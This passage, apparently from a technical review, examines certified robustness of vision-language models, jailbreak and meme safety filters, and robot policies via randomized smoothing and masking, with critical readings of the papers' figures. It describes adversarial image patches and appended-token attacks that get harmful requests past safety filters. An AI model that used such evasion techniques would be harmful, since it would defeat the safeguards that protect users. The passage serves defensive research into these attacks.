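Seferis and colleagues tested the moderation version on LLaVA 1.6 (7 billion parameters), with Google's language model Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) as the oracle. They used 40 harmful prompts that Qi and colleagues had collected, and up to 10,000 copies of the accompanying picture with added noise of $\sigma=0.5$. The model should refuse every prompt, so the correct label is always "harmless".

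They describe the average certified radius as similar to that of image classifiers. At least one prompt could not be certified because most of LLaVA's replies to it on the noisy copies were harmful, even though nobody had attacked the picture. They repeated the experiment with $\sigma=0.25$ and $\sigma=1$, with pictures chosen to match the prompts, and with the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Llama's votes were closer to unanimous, which they attribute to its stronger safety training.

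The method therefore runs on models of this size without any change to the network. But refusing harmful requests is a favourable test, because a model can often refuse from the words alone, in which case noise in the picture hardly matters. A model that refused every request would receive the largest possible radius. Seferis and colleagues did not test whether LLaVA can still answer ordinary questions about pictures with this much noise, and neither LLaVA nor its CLIP encoder was trained to handle such noise.

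### How many noisy copies are needed

Every vote now requires a full reply from the model and a judgement from the oracle, so 100,000 votes per picture are hardly practical. Seferis and colleagues derived a formula for the loss from using fewer. The lower bound on a share $p$ is roughly

$$p-z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},\qquad z=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\right),$$

and $z$ is 3.29 for $\alpha=0.001$. They insert this bound into the radius formula, approximate $\Phi^{-1}$ by a simpler function and divide by the radius for infinitely many copies. The result is

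$$\frac{R_n}{R_\infty}\approx 1-1.64\,\frac{z}{\sqrt n}.$$

The table combines this law with their timings on four Nvidia A100 GPUs.

| Noisy copies | Share of the full radius, by the law | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24% | 1.6 s |
| 100 | 46% | 2.8 s |
| 1,000 | 83% | about 38 s |
| 10,000 | 95% | – |

By this law, 100 copies give 49% of the radius that 10,000 give, and Seferis and colleagues measured about 50%. Exact calculations give similar ratios. For unanimous votes, the radius is 0.75 with 100 copies and 1.60 with 10,000, a ratio of 47%. If 99% of the votes agree, the radii are 0.67 and 1.11, a ratio of 61%.

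The factor of 1.64 varies more than the derivation assumes. Without the simpler function, it is about 2.5 for a share of 0.7, 1.3 for 0.95, 1.6 for 0.99 and 3.0 for 0.999. The law is a useful rule of thumb for an average over many prompts but can be far off for a single prompt.

Seferis and colleagues also claim that two to three orders of magnitude fewer copies are enough "with minimal loss". By their own law, going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 shrinks the radius by about 16%, which many users might accept, but going down to 100 shrinks it by more than half. Certified accuracy fell less, by about 15% when they used 80 to 100 copies instead of 10,000.

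They suggest using the law to predict from a handful of copies whether a prompt can be certified at all. An operator who does this should discard those copies and draw new ones for the certificate, because the usual confidence bound assumes that the number of copies was fixed in advance. Adding copies until the result looks good raises the error rate. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proposes confidence sequences, which stay valid when the operator decides during sampling how many copies to draw.

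### Answering every query by vote

An operator who relies on the certificate has to run many copies of every user's query and take a vote on the replies. In the timings, 50 copies take hardly longer than one reply because the GPUs process them in parallel, using capacity that would otherwise be idle. But Seferis and colleagues point out that a commercial service fills this capacity with other users' queries. For such a service, 100 copies take up nearly as much capacity as 100 separate queries.

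The system also abstains more often when it votes over fewer copies. With 100 copies and a permitted error rate of 0.001, at least 67 have to agree before the system can answer. If an attacker stays within the certified radius but lowers the true majority to 55%, the system abstains about 99% of the time. A content moderation system can then refuse, but a robot or a medical assistant may have no safe default.

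Long answers multiply the computation needed. A model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers would produce 200,000 tokens for a vote of 100. Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) describe a system of this kind for questions about medical images in *SafeMed-R1*. Their model, a version of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters, writes its reasoning and then puts the final answer between fixed markers. Only the final answer counts as a vote, so the system needs no oracle when the set of answers is fixed. However, the certificate does not cover the reasoning, which a doctor might read. They use one set of samples to choose the answer and another to bound its share of the votes. They present certification as part of the system but report no certified radii, and they say that certifying large models takes a lot of computation. Their main result, 84% accuracy under one attack compared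 with about 25% after ordinary fine-tuning, applies only to that attack.

Most chat systems choose each token at random from the model's probabilities, and Seferis and colleagues kept this default. The theorem still holds, but the vote share then averages over both the noise and the choice of tokens. Random token choices can split the vote even when the picture is clear. Always taking the most probable token removes this source of disagreement, although the certificate then applies to a different system.

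A certificate holds for a fixed prompt, but in a conversation, the prompt from the second turn on includes the model's earlier replies. An attacked picture could change the wording of the first reply without changing its class, and the certificate for the next turn would then no longer apply. An operator could avoid this by sending one standard text for each class, such as a fixed refusal. The history would then stay the same if the classes and the user's questions did. The radius for the conversation would be the smallest radius of any turn, and the total error rate would be at most the sum of the rates for each turn, or 1% for ten turns at 0.001 each. This works for refusals but not for open-ended descriptions.

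### Guarantees without an oracle

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) certifies text token by token. The attacker alters the training data rather than the picture, and the votes come from many models trained on separate parts of the data. The paper distinguishes stability, meaning that no token changes, from validity, meaning that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Stability is the right goal for a laboratory instruction, where a change from 2.3 to 2.2 grams may matter. In cleaning advice, the opening words are unimportant as long as the text never recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, so validity is enough.

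A certificate for one token assumes that all earlier tokens are unchanged, so each token in a reply has to be certified in turn, starting with the first. Ghitu and Wicker certified stability for eight tokens in one setting and validity over more than 20 tokens in another. They describe the time needed to generate a reply as an open challenge.

The same approach could in principle work with noisy pictures. All copies would vote on the first token, continue from the winner, vote on the second, and so on. If every token had a certified radius, the whole text would be certified up to the smallest radius. However, a single position with two equally good words would reduce that radius to almost zero.

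Other methods do not rely on classes. *Center Smoothing* (2021) bounds how much an output can change, which requires a measure of distance between replies. That distance would have to be large between "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets", although only one word differs. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a language model produces text outside its intended subject, as when a customer-service system starts to write about something else. This limits misuse but does not guarantee that a reply on the right subject is correct or stable.

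### Robot actions

When a model controls a robot, a wrong output is a physical movement. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) cites attacks that changed each colour value by at most 16/255 and cut the success rate of OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion parameters, from 95% to under 5%. Certification would be simple with the fixed list of commands that Seferis and colleagues propose, but Lu, Peng and colleagues note in *CertVLA* (2026) that models of this type usually produce sequences of continuous movements. Two such sequences are almost never identical, so counting exact matches fails, as it does with sentences.

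Lu and colleagues use masks instead of noise. Their attacker may change the pixels in any way within one region of the camera image that fits into a square of known size. The system has a fixed set of masks, chosen so that at least one completely covers the square wherever it is. It applies one mask to the image, computes an action, then adds each mask in turn as a second cover and checks whether the action stays about the same. One of these second masks must hide the attack, so if all checks pass, the action is close to one the model would have chosen without seeing the attacked region. With 64 masks, this takes 65 runs of the model if the first mask passes and about 4,160 if every mask has to be checked in full.

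The system repeats the test each time it queries the model for new actions, and it certifies a task only if every test passes. The table shows average results, in percent, on simulated tasks where attacks use a printed patch or an object's surface texture. "Certified" means the robot completed the task and passed every test.

| Robot model | Patch: completed / certified | Texture: completed / certified |
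|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0 / 82.5 | 70.3 / 56.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 / 94.0 | 78.0 / 76.8 |
| π0 | 83.5 / 61.8 | 84.0 / 62.5 |
| π0.5 | 90.8 / 76.5 | 94.5 / 88.5 |

In ten trials on a real robot, a patch reduced the success rate of π0.5 from 90% to 40%. The defence raised it to 60%, and half of those successes were certified.

These rates apply only to the attacks that Lu and colleagues ran. A different patch could make a check fail, and the robot would then carry out an uncertified action. A smoothing certificate, by contrast, covers every attack within its radius in advance. The certificate also guarantees only that the actions are close, not that the run succeeds. Lu and colleagues extend it to success only by assuming that every run with sufficiently close actions succeeds, which is most of what one would want to prove.

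The tolerance that defines "close" was set at the median from unattacked runs, so about half of new unattacked runs should fail at least one check. But OpenVLA-OFT passed every check in at least 94% of the patch runs, which suggests that the runs used to set the tolerance were not typical of the test. The proof holds for any tolerance, but a larger one allows larger deviations from the intended movement.

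*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) bounds how much a robot's actions change when its camera moves slightly. The bound comes from randomly sampled camera positions and holds with a chosen probability for new positions drawn in the same way. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who searches for the worst position.

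## What changes when the attacker can alter image and text together?

A smoothing certificate for LLaVA's replies holds for one fixed prompt, but whoever uploads the image usually writes the prompt too. Delattre and colleagues cite earlier attacks in which changing only the image or only the text often failed, while coordinated changes to both succeeded far more often. A certificate against such attacks needs a second kind of noise for the text, because tokens come from a fixed list and cannot change by small amounts.

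### Smoothing a text

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify filters that label a prompt harmful or harmless. They make noisy copies of the prompt by replacing each token with probability $\beta$. One version of the method replaces tokens with a mask symbol, and the other uses random different tokens from the vocabulary. The smoothed filter flags the prompt if the share of copies labelled harmful exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The certified radius is the number of tokens an attacker can replace without pushing that share below $\tau$. The certificate does not cover insertions or deletions.

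They also attacked existing defences by adding 20 tokens to harmful requests. Models with deterministic defences refused at most 2%, while models with randomised defences still refused between 62% and 88%. Chen and colleagues distrust the higher figures because 20 tokens are enough to make a harmful request look harmless to a filter. Randomness may only make the right tokens hard to find, so they wanted a proof.

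As in the proof for images, the worst possible filter first flags the noisy copies whose probability under the attacked prompt is lowest relative to their probability under the original, and it stops once it has flagged a share $p_A$ of the original's copies. With Gaussian noise, some cut-off on the ratio of these probabilities gives exactly this share, but with text there may be no such cut-off, because many copies have the same ratio and a cut-off must include or exclude all of them.

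Suppose $\beta=0.25$ and the attacker replaces one token. The old token is still visible in 75% of the original's copies. These copies cannot come from the attacked prompt, so their ratio is 0. In the other 25%, a mask hides the token and the ratio is 1. If the filter flags 90% of the original's copies, the worst-case filter flags all those that show the old token. It takes the remaining 15 percentage points from the masked copies, so it flags only some of them even though they are all tied at ratio 1.

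This is a fractional knapsack problem. Each noisy text $z$ is an item whose weight is its probability under the original prompt $x$ and whose value is its probability under the attacked prompt $x'$. The task is to fill a knapsack of size $p_A$ with as little value as possible:

$$\min_{0\le h(z)\le 1}\ \sum_z h(z)\,p(z\mid x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_z h(z)\,p(z\mid x)=p_A.$$

Taking the items in order of their ratio and splitting the last one gives the exact minimum, which is 15% in the example. For masking and $d$ exchanged tokens, the guaranteed share after the attack is

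$$p_{\text{adv}}\ \ge\ p_A-(1-\beta^d).$$

A filter that gives each text a single label cannot split an item, so ruling out splitting in the problem can give a better bound. But solving that version can take exponential time, and Chen and colleagues used the fractional version in all their experiments. They also prove that random replacement gives a radius at least as large as masking does at the same vote share, for all practical noise levels. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the two radii are almost equal.

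The table shows what share of the copies the filter must flag to be certified with masking at $\tau=0.000046$, the threshold in their experiments.

| Exchanged tokens | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 99.90% | 98.4% |
| 4 | 99.995% | 99.6% |
| 5 | impossible | 99.91% |

On 50 harmful requests, a filter built from GPT-4o reached an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens with random replacement and $\beta=0.1$. Each vote used a million noisy copies. Two tokens may be close to the largest desirable radius, because Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that changing about three tokens usually removes the harmful meaning, and a filter should not flag a request that is no longer harmful.

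In a second test, they simulated an attacker who adds text to the end of a prompt. They kept the first ten tokens of each prompt, appended 20 copies of a padding string and added noise to everything after the tenth token, because an operator does not know where an attacker's addition begins. With $\beta=0.25$, a filter built from Llama-3-8B reached an average radius of 6.41 exchanged tokens within that region, where the upper limit for any filter at this noise level and threshold was 7.

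The radii depend heavily on the threshold. When Chen and colleagues raised it to 0.1 or 0.5, the average radius fell to zero in six set-ups. This happens because, under the masking formula with $\beta=0.1$, the guaranteed share after one exchanged token cannot exceed 10%, even if the filter flags every noisy copy.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces masked words with synonyms and keeps only the largest cluster of similar copies, with the aim of enlarging text radii. Its theorem that this increases the radius assumes that clustering moves votes towards the winning class. *CluCERT* also measures the radius on a text that a language model has already shortened to its most important words. An attacker edits the full text, where one changed word could alter which words the language model keeps.

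### Why two certificates do not make a joint one

An image certificate covers changes to the image only if the text stays the same, and a text certificate covers changes to the text only if the image stays the same. Neither covers changes to both, even if each change is within its certified limit.

Delattre and colleagues show where the proof fails. If the noise on the text and the noise on the image are independent, the ratio for a noisy pair is the product of the text ratio $\gamma_1$ and the image ratio. With $\sigma=1$, an image change of length $r$ and $z$ for the position of the noisy image along the direction of the attack, its logarithm is

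$$\log\gamma=\log\gamma_1+rz-\frac{r^2}{2}.$$

The worst filter applies one cut-off to this sum. It may flag a pair with a high text ratio if the image ratio is low enough, or one with a high image ratio if the text ratio is low enough. Separate cut-offs for text and image cannot describe this trade-off.

In the counterexample, the noisy text takes two values, one with a ratio of 1 and one with a much larger ratio $M$. No two distributions can have these ratios, because the ratios must average 1 over the original's noisy copies. The argument still holds with other numbers. Suppose noisy copies of the original text show word *a* 80% of the time and word *b* 20% of the time, while copies of the attacked text show *a* 20% of the time and *b* 80% of the time. The ratios are then 0.25 for *a* and 4 for *b*. Suppose also that the filter flags 90% of the copies when both text and image are noisy,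 and that it decides by majority.

If the attacker changes only the text, the knapsack bound guarantees that the filter still flags 60% of the copies. If the attacker changes only the image, by a distance of $\sigma$, the Gaussian bound guarantees 61%. Both certificates are valid, but an attacker who makes both changes could reduce the share to 32%.

A simple, valid way to combine the two bounds is to apply one after the other. The text change can reduce the initial 90% to no less than 60%, and the image change can reduce that 60% to no less than 23%. This works for any filter, as long as the initial 90% comes from copies with both kinds of noise. But the true worst case is 32%, so chaining the bounds loses some of the radius.

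### Hybrid Randomized Smoothing

Delattre and colleagues compute the exact worst case in a method they call Hybrid Randomized Smoothing. The input is a text $x_1$ and an image $x_2$. The method draws a noisy text $Z_1$ by masking or random replacement and, independently, a noisy image $Z_2$ from $\mathcal N(x_2,\sigma^2I)$. The base filter $f$ returns 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", and the smoothed score is the unsafe share

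$$g(x)=\mathbb E\big[f(Z_1,Z_2)\big].$$

The image noise removes the difficulty with ties. Two noisy texts may have the same ratio, but each comes with a noisy image whose ratio varies continuously, so there is a cut-off $t$ for every share. For an attacked text $x_1'$ and an image change of length $r$, the cut-off is the only solution of

$$\sum_{z_1}p_1(z_1\mid x_1)\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}+\frac{\sigma}{r}\log\frac{t}{\gamma_1(z_1)}\right)=p_A.$$

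The left side adds up, over all noisy texts, how often the worst filter flags a copy of the original pair. It rises steadily with $t$, so a computer can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval. The same sum under the attacked distributions then gives the smallest possible unsafe share after the attack:

$$V=\sum_{z_1}p_1(z_1\mid x_1')\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{r}\log\frac{t}{\gamma_1(z_1)}-\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right).$$

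Delattre and colleagues prove that $V$ never rises as $r$ grows, so checking the largest permitted image change covers all smaller ones. Masking and random replacement treat all tokens alike, so every attack that changes $d$ tokens gives the same $V$. One calculation per value of $d$ is therefore enough, and there is no need to check every possible text, which would be infeasible.

To certify a pair, the method runs the filter on many noisy copies and computes a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the share that it labels unsafe. For each text budget $d$, it searches for the largest $r$ at which $V$ is still above the threshold $\tau$. It rounds the cut-off and the radius down, so numerical error cannot produce a false certificate. The result is a list of guarantees, such as one for no changed tokens and a large image radius, and another for two changed tokens and a smaller radius.

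For masking, the equation has a direct solution:

$$R=\sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p_A-1+\beta^d}{\beta^d}\right)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\beta^d}\right)\right].$$

When $d=0$, this is the ordinary Gaussian radius for a threshold $\tau$. The table gives the radius for $p_A=0.99$, $\beta=0.25$ and $\tau=0.000046$. Random replacement from a large vocabulary gives nearly the same values.

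| Changed tokens | Certified image radius |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 σ |
| 1 | 5.3 σ |
| 2 | 4.2 σ |
| 3 | 2.4 σ |
| 4 | none |

### Memes that are harmful only in combination

The main experiment uses LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model that takes an image, a text and a written safety policy and outputs "Safe" or "Unsafe". This output is already a label, so no oracle is necessary. Delattre and colleagues keep the policy fixed and run each noisy image through a denoiser before passing it to LLaVA-Guard.

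They started from a public collection of hateful memes and removed the writing from the pictures. They kept 400 pairs that LLaVA-Guard classified as unsafe even though it classified the text and the picture as safe separately. In one pair, the text is "Look how many people love you", which is an insult only when it appears with certain pictures. A certificate for the text or the picture alone would be useless for such pairs because neither is unsafe by itself.

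The attacker may append tokens to the text and change the image within an L2 radius. Each certificate uses 10,000 noisy copies, random replacement with $\beta=0.25$ and a permitted error rate of 0.01. The table gives the averages. The hybrid method's image radius accounts for one added token.

| Method | Image radius | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Noise on the text only | 0 | 3.26 |
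| Hybrid Randomized Smoothing | 3.76 | 3.07 |

These averages, which suggest little loss from certifying image and text together, cover only about 100 of the 400 pairs, those for which the text-only or the hybrid method certified something. If the other 300 count as zero, the hybrid averages fall to about 0.9 for the image and 0.8 tokens for the text. The two methods also ran separate votes, so the gap of 0.23 between their image radii doesn't measure how much the radius shrinks at a fixed vote share when the guarantee must also cover one changed token. In the masking example above, covering the first changed token reduces the image radius by 0.9 σ.

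For a combined attack with three added tokens and an image change of 0.5, the method certified 38% of the pairs with $\sigma=0.5$ and 36% with $\sigma=1$. With five or more added tokens, it certified almost no pairs, even when the image hardly changed. The noise and the number of copies explain most of this. With $\beta=0.25$, the method can certify a pair against five tokens only if at most two of the 10,000 copies are labelled safe, and against six tokens even a unanimous vote is not enough.

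Stronger text noise raises the limit on added tokens. Delattre and colleagues tried four noise levels, probably on only 17 pairs, since every percentage they report matches a whole number of pairs out of 17. With $\beta=0.1$ they certified 82% of the pairs, against an average of 2.3 added tokens. With $\beta=1$ they certified 41%, all against 8 added tokens, the largest number they considered. At $\beta=1$ the noise replaces every added token, so none of the attacker's added text reaches the filter.

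A weakness of this set-up is that the operator has to know where the original prompt ends, because the noise affects only the text after it. That is realistic when a program attaches outside text to its own instructions, but not when one user writes the whole message. An operator who knows the boundary could also cut off everything after it, unless the filter needs that text.

If the attacker may change any token, the noise has to cover the whole text. The average budget is then 0.33 tokens for the hybrid method and 1.02 for text noise alone. At $\beta=0.25$, the smoothed filter recognises only about a third of the unsafe pairs, compared with more than 90% when the noise covers only the added part. Delattre and colleagues point out that changing one word, for example from "love" to "hate", can alter a meme's meaning, so a large radius would be impossible for some pairs.

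Pairs that are unsafe only in combination are also uncommon, making up 7.5% of the 1,680 samples in MM-SafetyBench, a general test set. The averages there were similar, at 3.62 tokens and an image radius of 3.37.

Certifying one pair took about 500 seconds on an Nvidia H100 GPU, compared with 156 seconds for image noise alone. The new equation accounts for less than a second of this. Almost all the time goes into running LLaVA-Guard, because the method repeats the vote for several text budgets. A version with a single vote took 44 seconds but reduced the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55 in that test.

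### A threshold of one in 20,000

All these certificates use Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.000046. The smoothed filter therefore labels a pair unsafe if LLaVA-Guard flags more than about one in 21,700 noisy copies. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.000046)=-3.91$, the threshold adds 3.91 σ to every image radius that a majority vote would give.

| Share of copies flagged | Radius with a majority vote | Radius with the threshold 0.000046 |
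|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.33 σ | 6.24 σ |
| 50% | 0 | 3.91 σ |
| 10% | none | 2.63 σ |
| 1% | none | 1.58 σ |

The table of averages does not state $\sigma$, which is needed to work out how much of the reported radius of 3.99 comes from the threshold. It is almost certainly 1, since another table for $\sigma=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ contains the same average of 3.07 tokens. It cannot be 0.5, because even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies would then give a radius of only 3.61. With $\sigma=1$, an image with a radius of exactly 3.99 has an unsafe share of about 53%, and a majority vote would certify it only up to a radius of 0.08.

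The joint certificates depend even more on the threshold. With $\beta=0.25$, the guaranteed share after one added token cannot exceed about 25%, so a majority vote would certify no pair against even one added token. Chen and colleagues' radii of zero at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 agree with this calculation. Delattre and colleagues describe their results as "qualitatively stable" under changes to the threshold, but that cannot be true for large changes.

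A safety filter can reasonably use a threshold below one half, because missing a harmful input may be worse than blocking a harmless one. Delattre and colleagues call their threshold conservative because an attacker has to push the share of copies flagged as unsafe below 0.0046% to get through. They add that certification requires the filter to be highly confident about the original input. But the image radius does not require high confidence, since an input flagged in 1% of its copies still receives a radius of 1.58 σ.

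A low threshold causes false alarms. If LLaVA-Guard labels one in 20,000 noisy copies of a harmless holiday picture unsafe, the picture's unsafe share is 0.00005 and the smoothed filter should block it. The filter is usable only if this is rare, but Delattre and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. They checked that noise alone did not make LLaVA-Guard call their material unsafe, but they do not say how many noisy copies they tested.

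Chen and colleagues set the threshold by running their text filters on harmless prompts from MTBench, a set of ordinary questions for chatbots. They warn that this calibration is not an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. The value itself may come from a confidence bound. If a filter flags none of 100,000 noisy copies, the upper bound on its true share at 99% confidence is

$$1-0.01^{1/100000}\approx 0.000046.$$

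Whatever its origin, a value calibrated on text filters says little about how LLaVA-Guard handles noisy pictures.

Such a filter is also slow. Clearing a harmless input with 99% confidence requires checking 100,000 copies without a flag, which takes about 26 minutes at the speed reported for image noise. With only 10,000 copies, an attacked input whose share of flagged copies is just above the threshold has a 63% chance of producing no flags. The operator would then let the input through, although the certificate would still be correct because it concerns the exact share.

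Delattre and colleagues' own attack also shows how much the outcome depends on the decision threshold. They attacked 20 examples within the certified budgets and report 74% for "Safe". This is probably the average share of noisy copies labelled safe. They describe it as the fraction of trials in which the safe share crossed the threshold, but that would make most of the certificates false. If it is the average share, the attack broke no certificate, although a majority vote would have let most of these memes through.

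### Keeping only parts of each input

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a joint certificate that uses no added noise. It assumes an attacker who can arbitrarily change a limited number of elements in each input, such as pixels, video frames or audio frames. The method randomly keeps $k_i$ of the $n_i$ elements of each input, removes the rest and runs the model. It repeats this many times and returns the most common answer.

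The certificate depends on how often the kept elements include none that the attacker changed. If the attacker changes $r_i$ elements of input $i$, the probability of this is

$$Q=\prod_i\binom{n_i-r_i}{k_i}\Big/\binom{n_i}{k_i}.$$

In all such cases the model sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. Only the remaining share $1-Q$ of the votes can change, and each can move from the winner to the runner-up. Apart from a tiny rounding term, the answer is therefore safe if

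$$p_A-p_B\ \ge\ 2(1-Q).$$

In one emotion-recognition experiment, the method kept 5 of 108 video frames and 1,000 of 79,380 audio frames. With 8 changed frames in each input, $Q$ is about 0.61 and the winning label has to lead by 78 percentage points. The method certified more than 40% of the test clips, while an older method that draws from one common pool of video and audio frames certified none. With 10 changed frames in each input, the required lead rises to 93 points. The method certified no clips there, and could not have, because every experiment used 100 votes, which cannot prove a lead of more than about 87 points.

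In the other experiment, the task was to mark the drivable road in pairs of colour and depth images, and the new method again did better than the older one at every budget. Neither task involves text. Wang, Fu and colleagues also trained their models on inputs with most elements removed, which would take a lot of compute for a large vision-language model.

Delattre and colleagues tried the same idea with LLaVA-Guard on about 100 of their memes and report that it certified none. When they kept half of the text tokens and image patches, the average unsafe share fell from 100% to 12%, and when they kept 5%, it fell to 1.8%. They explain, plausibly, that the insult depends on a few words and parts of the picture, and removing any of them removes the insult, whereas a facial expression is visible in many frames.

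However, the zero does not come from a fair comparison. According to their table, no meme had an unsafe share above the threshold. But with an average share of 12%, at least one meme must have been far above 0.000046. They apparently used a stricter threshold for this method, probably one half. With the low threshold, certifying a meme against one changed token would still require a share above 50% when half the elements remain, and above 5% when one in twenty remains. The averages are well below both values, so the method would probably still fail on most memes, but not necessarily on all.

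### Guarantees of other kinds

Delattre and colleagues also discuss two methods with different aims. COMMIT (2025) certifies systems that combine several sensors, such as those in a car. It covers geometric transformations of the scene and uses continuous noise, so it does not apply to word substitutions or arbitrary pixel changes. Knowledge Continuity (2024) measures how smoothly a model's performance changes across its internal representations. Its guarantee is probabilistic and does not rule out a harmful change within a given number of token changes and a given image radius.

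A joint radius is easy to derive if the model processes each input separately and only averages the class scores at the end, a design called late fusion. Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Negative Learning*, prove such a bound for two inputs. Let $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ be the leads of the correct class over a rival in the two separate models, $w_1$ and $w_2$ the weights in the average, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ the Lipschitz constants of the leads. No joint change smaller than

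$$R=\frac{w_1\xi_1+w_2\xi_2}{\sqrt{(w_1L_1)^2+(w_2L_2)^2}}$$

in the L2 norm can put the rival ahead. With equal weights, leads of 2 and 1 and constants of 4 and 3, the radius is 0.6. Here the two inputs do combine neatly, because the total lead is a sum and each change can reduce only its own term.

The formula gives a certificate only with proven values for $L_1$ and $L_2$, and proving them is the same obstacle as for any network with attention. Gong and colleagues use the bound to motivate a training method and test that method with random noise, which does not establish a radius for any input. The L2 norm also measures changes to word vectors, not token substitutions. Late fusion with fixed weights gives a sentence the same influence on the score whatever the picture shows, so such a model could not judge a sentence that is friendly beside one picture and insulting beside another. LLaVA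 does not use this design.

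## How do the certified radii compare with the changes attackers make?

Papers on image attacks usually state the size of a change in the L-infinity norm, while most smoothing certificates use the L2 norm. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, name 8 and 16 brightness steps per colour value as the sizes that have received most attention. An attack that changes each of $d$ colour values by $\epsilon$ has an L2 norm of

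$$\|\delta\|_2=\epsilon\sqrt d.$$

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is 388. A change of 8/255 in every value therefore has an L2 norm of 388 × 8/255, or 12.2. At 336 by 336 pixels, the input size of LLaVA-1.5, the norm is 18.3. Conversely, an L2 radius $R$ guarantees an L-infinity radius of only $R/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of values in the picture.

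| L2 radius | Brightness steps covered in every value, 224 pixels | The same, 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 1.6 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| 3.0 | 1.97 | 1.31 |
| 12.2 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 18.3 | 12 | 8 |

With $\sigma=0.5$ and 10,000 votes, no system can certify a radius above 1.6. On ImageNet, the smoothing systems compared earlier certified between 12% and 29% of pictures at radius 3. LLaVA-Guard's radii of almost 4 cover less than three steps, and they depend on a decision threshold of about one vote in 20,000.

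An ordinary image file stores brightness in whole steps, and changing every value by even one step falls outside a radius of 0.5. That radius does cover a one-step change to 11% of the values, or an eight-step change to about 250 of them.

More noise would enlarge the radius, but certifying a radius of 12.2 with 100,000 unanimous votes would require $\sigma$ to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. The ordinary accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' classifier had already fallen to 44% at $\sigma=1$.

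### What the dimension theorems prove

Dividing by $\sqrt d$ to get an L-infinity guarantee from noise designed for the L2 norm may look wasteful. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give similarly natural guarantees for other norms, and for some norms they do. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 14% to 25% at a radius of 4 in the L1 norm (the sum of absolute changes) by using uniform noise instead of Laplace noise.

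For the L-infinity norm, Blum and colleagues proved that no distribution can avoid the loss. Suppose the noise $\eta$ protects every possible base model against changes of up to $\epsilon$ per value whenever the top class leads by more than $\delta$. The average variance per colour value must then satisfy

$$\frac1d\,\mathbb E\|\eta\|_2^2\ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon^2 d}{800}\cdot\frac{1-\delta}{\delta^2}.$$

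The required variance grows in proportion to the number of colour values, $d$. To protect every base model, the noise must make the original and attacked pictures hard to tell apart. The most distant permitted pictures lie at an L2 distance of $\epsilon\sqrt d$ from the original, in many perpendicular directions. The noise must be wide in each of these directions, and the variances add up by Pythagoras' theorem.

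Blum and colleagues conclude that Gaussian noise followed by division by $\sqrt d$ is almost optimal. This is true of how the required noise grows with image size, but at a given size Gaussian smoothing can need far more noise than their inequality requires. For $\epsilon=8/255$, 224 pixels and a lead of 0.5, the inequality requires a standard deviation of at least 0.61, while Gaussian smoothing needs 18, about 30 times as much.

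Yang, Duan and colleagues fixed a minimum level of usefulness and asked how large the radius can then be. They require that the noise leave any two pictures at least 1 apart distinguishable, meaning that some base model's vote share differs noticeably between them. For a fixed lead, the radius in the L$p$ norm is then at most of the order

$$\min\big(1,\ d^{\,1/p-1/2}\big),$$

which is $1/\sqrt d$ for L-infinity. Gaussian noise achieves this rate. The theorem even covers noise that changes from picture to picture. Yang, Duan and colleagues also discuss a concurrent result by Kumar and colleagues, which shows a loss with dimension for certain families of noise. Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*, examined the limits of the method in the same year.

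Higher resolution therefore weakens the L-infinity guarantee if the noise level stays the same. Going from 224 to 336 pixels per side multiplies $\sqrt d$ by 1.5, so the same L2 radius covers a one-third smaller change when every colour value changes by the same amount. Interval bounds are not subject to these theorems and certify L-infinity changes directly, but so far only in small networks.

*Completing the Picture* extends the negative results to the L2 norm, for any continuous noise that is symmetric about zero. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives the bound from *Completing the Picture* (2021) as

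$$R<\frac{5}{\sqrt d}\;\Psi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p_A}{1-5\times10^{-7}}\right),$$

where $\Psi^{-1}(p)$ is the radius of the ball that contains a share $p$ of the noise. It concludes that the limit shrinks as $d$ grows, but that depends on the noise. With Gaussian noise, nearly every noise vector has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt d$. The two square roots cancel, and the limit is about $5\sigma$ at any resolution. The L2 radius would shrink only if the total length of the noise stayed fixed while the picture grew.

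### Can smoothing avoid the loss?

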